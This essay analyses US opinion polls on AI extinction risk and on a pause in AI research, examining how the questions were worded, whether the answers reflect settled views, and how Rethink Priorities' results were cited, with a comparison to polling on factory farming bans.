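In its second poll, YouGov tried to give people more room to dismiss the danger. It asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and it asked how concerned people were only if they had not called extinction from AI impossible. The results were almost the same as in the first poll, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, so the order of the first poll's questions had probably not inflated the level of concern.

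But the second poll also gives good reason to doubt that people were estimating a risk. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about the nine causes, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and 83% about at least one of the nine. Extinction by nuclear weapons cannot be more likely than extinction by all causes combined. YouGov's explanation was that mentioning a specific cause makes people readier to say they are concerned.

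Elsey and Moss avoided the word and asked separately about likelihood and daily worry. They also specified time frames. YouGov had found that 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but its question gave no time frame, so people could have been thinking of the distant future. When Elsey and Moss asked about the next 50 years, 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely.

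How worried the public appears depends heavily on the question asked. Monmouth found 55% at least somewhat worried that AI "could eventually pose a threat" to the human race, YouGov found 46% concerned, and Elsey and Moss found 28% who worried a fair amount or more about AI in daily life. These results are compatible because the questions measured different things.

### Were the answers real opinions?

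Few critics seem to have addressed Rethink Priorities' surveys directly. None of the seven Effective Altruism Forum comments on the April write-up attacked the wording of the pause question. AI Impacts cautions that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda and may decide whether to release a survey based on the results, but this concern is about which surveys get published, not how the questions were worded.

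Other AI polls have drawn harsher criticism. In *Polling as Propaganda*, ITIF, a think tank that favours technological innovation, attacked a 2026 survey by Blue Rose Research. ITIF complained that Blue Rose made people choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. Blue Rose also tested a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF considered baseless. These complaints are serious, but they do not apply to Elsey and Moss's question about a pause, which gave both sides and made no such claims.

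Elsey and Moss themselves raised the objection that answers may be pseudo-opinions, which can be easily swayed and have little to do with anything people believe. The objection applies here, and similar results under different wordings do not refute it. A person with no view about AI labs might still feel that caution is generally wise, and would then approve of a "pause" however the pollster described it.

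Rethink Priorities' staff argued that good methods exist for polling on unfamiliar issues, and thought YouGov had made little use of them. Elsey and Moss's neutral option, deadlines and separate question about daily worry are sensible precautions. However, only 4% of their respondents said they did not know whether they supported a pause, which seems low for a proposal three weeks old. When Public First asked about a research ban, 13% answered "don't know".

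Some evidence suggests that the support did not come purely from ignorance. Under all three of YouGov's wordings, people who often used AI tools were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause. They were also more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure. Monmouth found similar levels of worry about AI's threat to humanity among people who had heard a lot about recent developments and people who had heard little or nothing. If unfamiliarity were producing these answers, support and worry should have been lower among the better informed. However, people can use ChatGPT often without having thought about a moratorium, and a sample of 1,000 cannot have included very many frequent users.

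Careless or joking answers are a smaller problem. AI Impacts notes that 6%, 10% and 22% of respondents in three polls thought AI was already smarter than humans, and suspects that AI surveys attract unusually many people who will agree to strange claims. Such answers could seriously distort a small figure, such as the 9% who thought extinction within ten years at least moderately likely, but they could not produce a two-to-one lead for a pause.

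Some answers may also not reflect a settled belief, since most people have none on most subjects. The 51% would then be a first reaction, which is worth knowing if the issue is about to reach a wider public. To find out how firm the support was, Elsey and Moss could have questioned the same people again later, or given them stronger arguments on each side and seen how many changed their minds. YouGov's total for the version without context was steady, at 57% in April and 56% in June, but many individuals could have switched sides in both directions without changing it much.

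## How were the results used, and do they show real public backing?

Rethink Priorities announced its results to the press on 28 September 2023, more than five months after the April survey. According to the headline, most of the public wanted AI to be regulated, "believing that AI risk mitigation is a global priority". In April, 70% wanted an FDA-style regulator, and in June, 59% agreed with the CAIS statement, so each half of the headline had majority support.

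The word "believing" is misleading because it joins answers from two surveys seven weeks apart as though one explained the other. The share of the public holding both views could be as low as 29% (70 + 59 − 100). Elsey and Moss had also found only a weak link between wanting regulation and thinking extinction likely, so people may have wanted a regulator for other reasons.

The headline also left out the low level of worry. Rethink Priorities reported it further down the release, along with the finding that AI ranked last among five possible causes of extinction. The full release gave a fair picture, but a journalist who only skimmed it would have missed these findings.

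### Who cited the surveys?

Most of the visible citations of the surveys come from researchers who compile polls and from effective altruists debating one another. There is little evidence that news outlets, officials, the Future of Life Institute or the campaign group PauseAI relied on them.

In September 2023, AI Impacts listed the 51% to 25% result beside four other polls on a pause, and concluded that most people supported pausing some AI development but not banning AI. That summary gives strong support in YouGov's August poll as 58%, but AI Impacts' fuller list shows that 58% is total support, with 36% strongly in support and 22% somewhat.

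In GovAI's polling review, published in January 2025, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues cite the April survey's finding that 70% "leaned yes or supported" an FDA-like agency to regulate AI. Some of that support was presumably not very firm. They also list the June survey among studies of extreme risks. They conclude that the public generally supports AI governance, but they base this on many other polls as well.

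Advocates used the pause result in debates on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2023, Holly Elmore, who campaigned for an indefinite global moratorium on the most advanced models, cited it to argue that the public would be receptive. She relied more on YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, and mentioned Rethink Priorities' 51% in passing as a replication of YouGov's poll.

The pollsters had asked about a temporary pause on some kinds of AI research, and her proposal went well beyond that. An August 2023 poll by the AI Literacy Lab, also in GovAI's review, came closer to her proposal. In that poll, 57% of US adults said AI development should stop until a global ethical framework was in place. This suggests that an open-ended pause may not be much less popular than a short one. However, a poll of Americans can't show that people elsewhere want a global moratorium.

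In another Forum discussion, someone suggested that a pause was outside the Overton window, the range of ideas considered politically acceptable. A Rethink Priorities staff member cited the 51% to 25% result in reply. This is probably the best use anyone made of the figure, because an idea that half the public supports when they hear it described is not fringe among the public, though it may still be among legislators.

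One participant in the 2023 debate doubted that public support should count for much. In many countries, more people call genetically modified food unsafe than safe, despite a strong scientific consensus that it is safe. This is a good reason not to treat polls as evidence of how dangerous AI is. But Elmore cited them mainly to show that politicians could back a pause without much risk to themselves, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the voters are right.

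Three years later, Moss cited the surveys in a Forum comment. He gave the 15% median estimate for extinction and said that a separate survey had found "strong public support for a pause", though "strong" is a generous word for 51% support. He noted the surveys' age and said he would expect concern to be higher now.

### Did Rethink Priorities publish selectively?

AI Impacts warns of a possible agenda and possible selective publication for both of Rethink Priorities' surveys, and it gives the same warning about the polling group Data for Progress. It does not accuse either organisation of hiding results.

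The suspicion has some basis. Rethink Priorities kept the answers to three of its June questions private, so outsiders can't tell whether they would complicate the published findings. Moss says the survey team works mainly on private commissions for effective altruism organisations and groups focused on the long-term future. Its public surveys are therefore a small and possibly unusual part of its work.

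A similar question arose about Rethink Priorities' research on animals. A commenter on *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, a write-up of surveys from 2022, asked about very similar surveys that the organization had run in 2019. The commenter had found them useful but did not know whether they had been published, and said that the Sentience Institute, another think tank, had held off on similar work while waiting. Slow publication would explain this just as well as concealment.

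Selective release could not have inflated the pause result very much through luck alone. Suppose that Rethink Priorities had run the same survey five times and published only the highest figure for support. With 2,444 respondents, the standard error on a figure near 50% is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,444) ≈ 1.0 point,

and the highest of five such results will on average be about 1.2 standard errors above the true value. The published figure would therefore be about 1.2 points too high.

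Choosing among differently worded questions could have a much larger effect. But YouGov had already published higher figures for a pause, up to 69%, so an organisation that wanted to exaggerate support had little to gain by adding a figure of 51%. The charge of exaggeration is stronger against the overall impression given by Rethink Priorities' AI polling than against that one figure.

### The comparison with factory farming

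In the 2023 debate, one participant argued that the public already wanted AI developers to go slowly, so advocates should concentrate on policymakers. Tyler Johnston, who had worked on corporate campaigns for farmed animals, doubted that the public was on side. Johnston pointed out that almost half of US adults tell pollsters they support a ban on factory farming, and that vaguely agreeing with an idea when asked is different from actively supporting a specific policy. Johnston proposed a harder test: how AI ranks among the issues people say will decide their votes.

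The farming figure comes from a poll that the Sentience Institute ran with the polling company Ipsos (*New poll shows majority uncomfortable with animal farming*, 2017). Among people with an opinion, 49% supported a ban on factory farming and 47% a ban on slaughterhouses. The poll also found that 97% agreed that eating meat was a personal choice and that nobody had the right to tell them what to do about it. Most of the people who wanted to close the slaughterhouses probably hadn't thought the idea through.

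Someone from Rethink Priorities replied that Johnston was broadly right, but that the gap should be smaller for AI. Most respondents eat factory-farmed products, so they see a ban on factory farming as against their own interest, but they don't see a pause on AI that way. Most people also think factory farming is bad and know that others do, so they may feel they ought to support a ban. According to the reply, a question about AI creates less of this pressure.

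The point about self-interest is sound, but it also explains why it was easy for respondents to support a pause. They gave up nothing they could see, and nobody told them how a pause might affect them, such as by delaying new medicines. According to GovAI's review, polls on AI policy seldom present such trade-offs.

The evidence against social desirability bias is weaker than the reply suggests. According to the reply, Rethink Priorities had looked for such bias and found none in either direction. This appears to refer to the April question about other people's views on extinction, which was not about a pause and gave ambiguous results.

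The reply also said that support was close to 15% when Rethink Priorities repeated the farming polls. This figure is for a ban on slaughterhouses, so it should be compared with the earlier polls on slaughterhouses, where 39% to 43% of all respondents were in favour.

In 2022, Rethink Priorities changed the question to explain what a slaughterhouse was, present the ban as a proposal from members of Congress, and give an argument on each side. It told respondents that opponents say people have a right to eat meat and that current practices provide it at an affordable price. In a first survey of 700 people, a random half also had to explain their answers.

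| Rethink Priorities' slaughterhouse surveys (2022) | Support | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, no explanation required | 20.4% | 62.7% | 16.9% |
| First survey, explanation required | 7.9% | 75.3% | 16.9% |
| Second survey (2,698 people), explanation required | 15.7% | 67.7% | 16.6% |

Support was already down to roughly 20% (range 11% to 35%) among respondents who were not asked for reasons. Asking for reasons may have lowered it further. Before weighting, the two halves of the sample differed by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

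The April question on a pause also presented both sides, and 51% supported a pause, less than ten points below YouGov's figure for the version without any context. If support had fallen by about half, as it did for closing slaughterhouses, it should have been below 30%. The much smaller gap is the best argument for taking the 51% seriously.

The comparison between slaughterhouses and the pause isn't conclusive, because the slaughterhouse question was a harder test of support. People reading about slaughterhouses learned that they stood to lose something, while people reading about a pause learned only that some technology leaders disagreed with others. Elsey and Moss also did not ask people for their reasons.

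Respondents may also have misunderstood what they were supporting. In 2018, the researchers Norwood and Murray asked people who backed a ban on slaughterhouses whether they had realised that they could not eat meat without slaughterhouses, and 27% said no. With those people removed, support for the ban fell from 47% to 34%. Pollsters could similarly ask supporters of an AI pause which systems they had in mind, and whether they would still support the pause if it delayed something they wanted.

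Real votes suggest that the 15% figure may understate support for a farming ban. According to the commenter on the 2022 write-up, 37% of Swiss voters supported a ban on factory farming. In Sioux Falls, South Dakota, 48% voted in November 2022 to keep new slaughterhouses out of the city, although the group behind that measure did not object to slaughterhouses elsewhere. Neither vote was on the question Rethink Priorities asked, but both followed public debate, and they show that support depends heavily on the exact proposal.

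### How much did people care?

AI did badly on Johnston's test in 2023. AI Impacts, citing Gallup, reported that fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important political issue. When Fox News asked how concerned people were about 16 issues, AI ranked 13th, even though 56% were concerned about it.

Public opinion on factory farming is similar. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* found substantial support for a ban but almost no sense that it was urgent.

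| | Support | Oppose | Neutral | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on some AI research (Rethink Priorities) | 51% | 25% | 20% | Under 1% call AI the most important issue (Gallup) |
| Ban on factory farming, US (Social Change Lab) | 45% | 30% | 25% | 1% put factory farming among the top three issues |

The salience questions differ because an issue can reach a respondent's top three more easily than first place, and because Gallup asked about problems in general rather than about a pause. Still, Johnston's comparison seems stronger on salience than on wording. A pause had more support and less opposition than a farming ban, but hardly anyone seems to have considered either subject a leading national issue.

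Politicians have to consider who will vote on an issue as well as who agrees. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the people who support a pause would change their vote over it, compared with 4% of those who oppose it, perhaps because they work in the industry. With 51% in support and 25% opposed, supporters would move about 0.5% of the electorate (0.51 × 1%) and opponents 1% (0.25 × 4%), so opponents would have twice the influence with about half as many people.

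In Johnston's account of pressure campaigns, companies make a similar calculation and tend to give in when they would lose more by resisting than by complying. Switching to cage-free eggs costs a limited amount, so a moderate campaign can succeed. An AI company that thinks it is racing to build an enormously valuable technology could lose far more by stopping, and mild public approval of a pause is unlikely to outweigh that loss.

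Support for a pause can be real even if the issue is a low priority for voters. In YouGov's August 2023 poll, 36% of Americans strongly supported a six-month pause and 8% strongly opposed one, and total support was about the same as in April. A legislator who already wanted a pause could reasonably conclude that voting for it would be safe, but one who did not want a pause had little reason to fear losing votes over it.

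In a June 2023 Ipsos poll, also listed by AI Impacts, 83% of respondents did not trust AI companies to develop the technology responsibly, but 72% did not trust the federal government to regulate it. Many people who told pollsters they wanted a regulator must have doubted it would do the job well, which could give opponents of a particular bill an effective argument.

Later polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI, but not how many would base their vote on it. In June 2026, the share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was the same as in 2023. That question measures mood rather than support for any policy. The result doesn't show the rise in concern that Moss expected, though people could have become more intensely concerned without changing their answer.

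A recent NBC News poll found that voters' views of AI were, on balance, more negative than their views of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports this result and argues that focusing on job losses, cyberattacks and surveillance may be the way to get the public to care about more extreme risks. But voters can dislike AI without wanting a pause, and even those who dislike it a good deal can still vote based on other issues, such as grocery prices.
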